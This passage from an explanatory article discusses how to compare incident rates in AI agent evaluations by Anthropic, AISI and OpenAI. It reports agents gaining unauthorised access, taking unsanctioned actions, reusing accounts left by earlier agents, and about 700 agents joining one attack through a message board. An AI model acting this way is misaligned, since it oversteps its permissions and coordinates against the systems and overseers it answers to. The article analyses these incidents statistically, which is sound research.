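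Evaluation results are hard to compare, even though the number of runs is known. Anthropic found unauthorised access in one run in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12, about 1,900 times as often. But Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, whereas AISI also counted failed attempts and had deliberately given its agents internet access.

The runs weren't independent either. Some of AISI's agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. At OpenAI, about 700 agents joined one attack through one message board, which could count as 700 failures or as one. AISI's five other models took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs, but with so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 7 percent, even if the runs were independent.

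Evaluations of dangerous abilities are also designed to bring out the worst a model can do. Testers switch off safeguards, set very hard tasks and sometimes allow far more reasoning than a customer could buy, so the rates they find are probably higher than in ordinary use. But ordinary use involves many more sessions, and a rate 100 times lower across 1,000 times as many sessions would still produce ten times as many incidents. Ordinary users may also give an agent direct access to live data, as Lemkin did.

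The law firm Lowenstein Sandler concludes that two disclosures in nine days, by OpenAI and Anthropic, don't establish a pattern across the industry. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out which safeguards were active during an incident, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agent would have gone further under other conditions. The answers would help explain an incident, but estimating how often incidents happen in ordinary use would still require counting ordinary runs, including the harmless ones.
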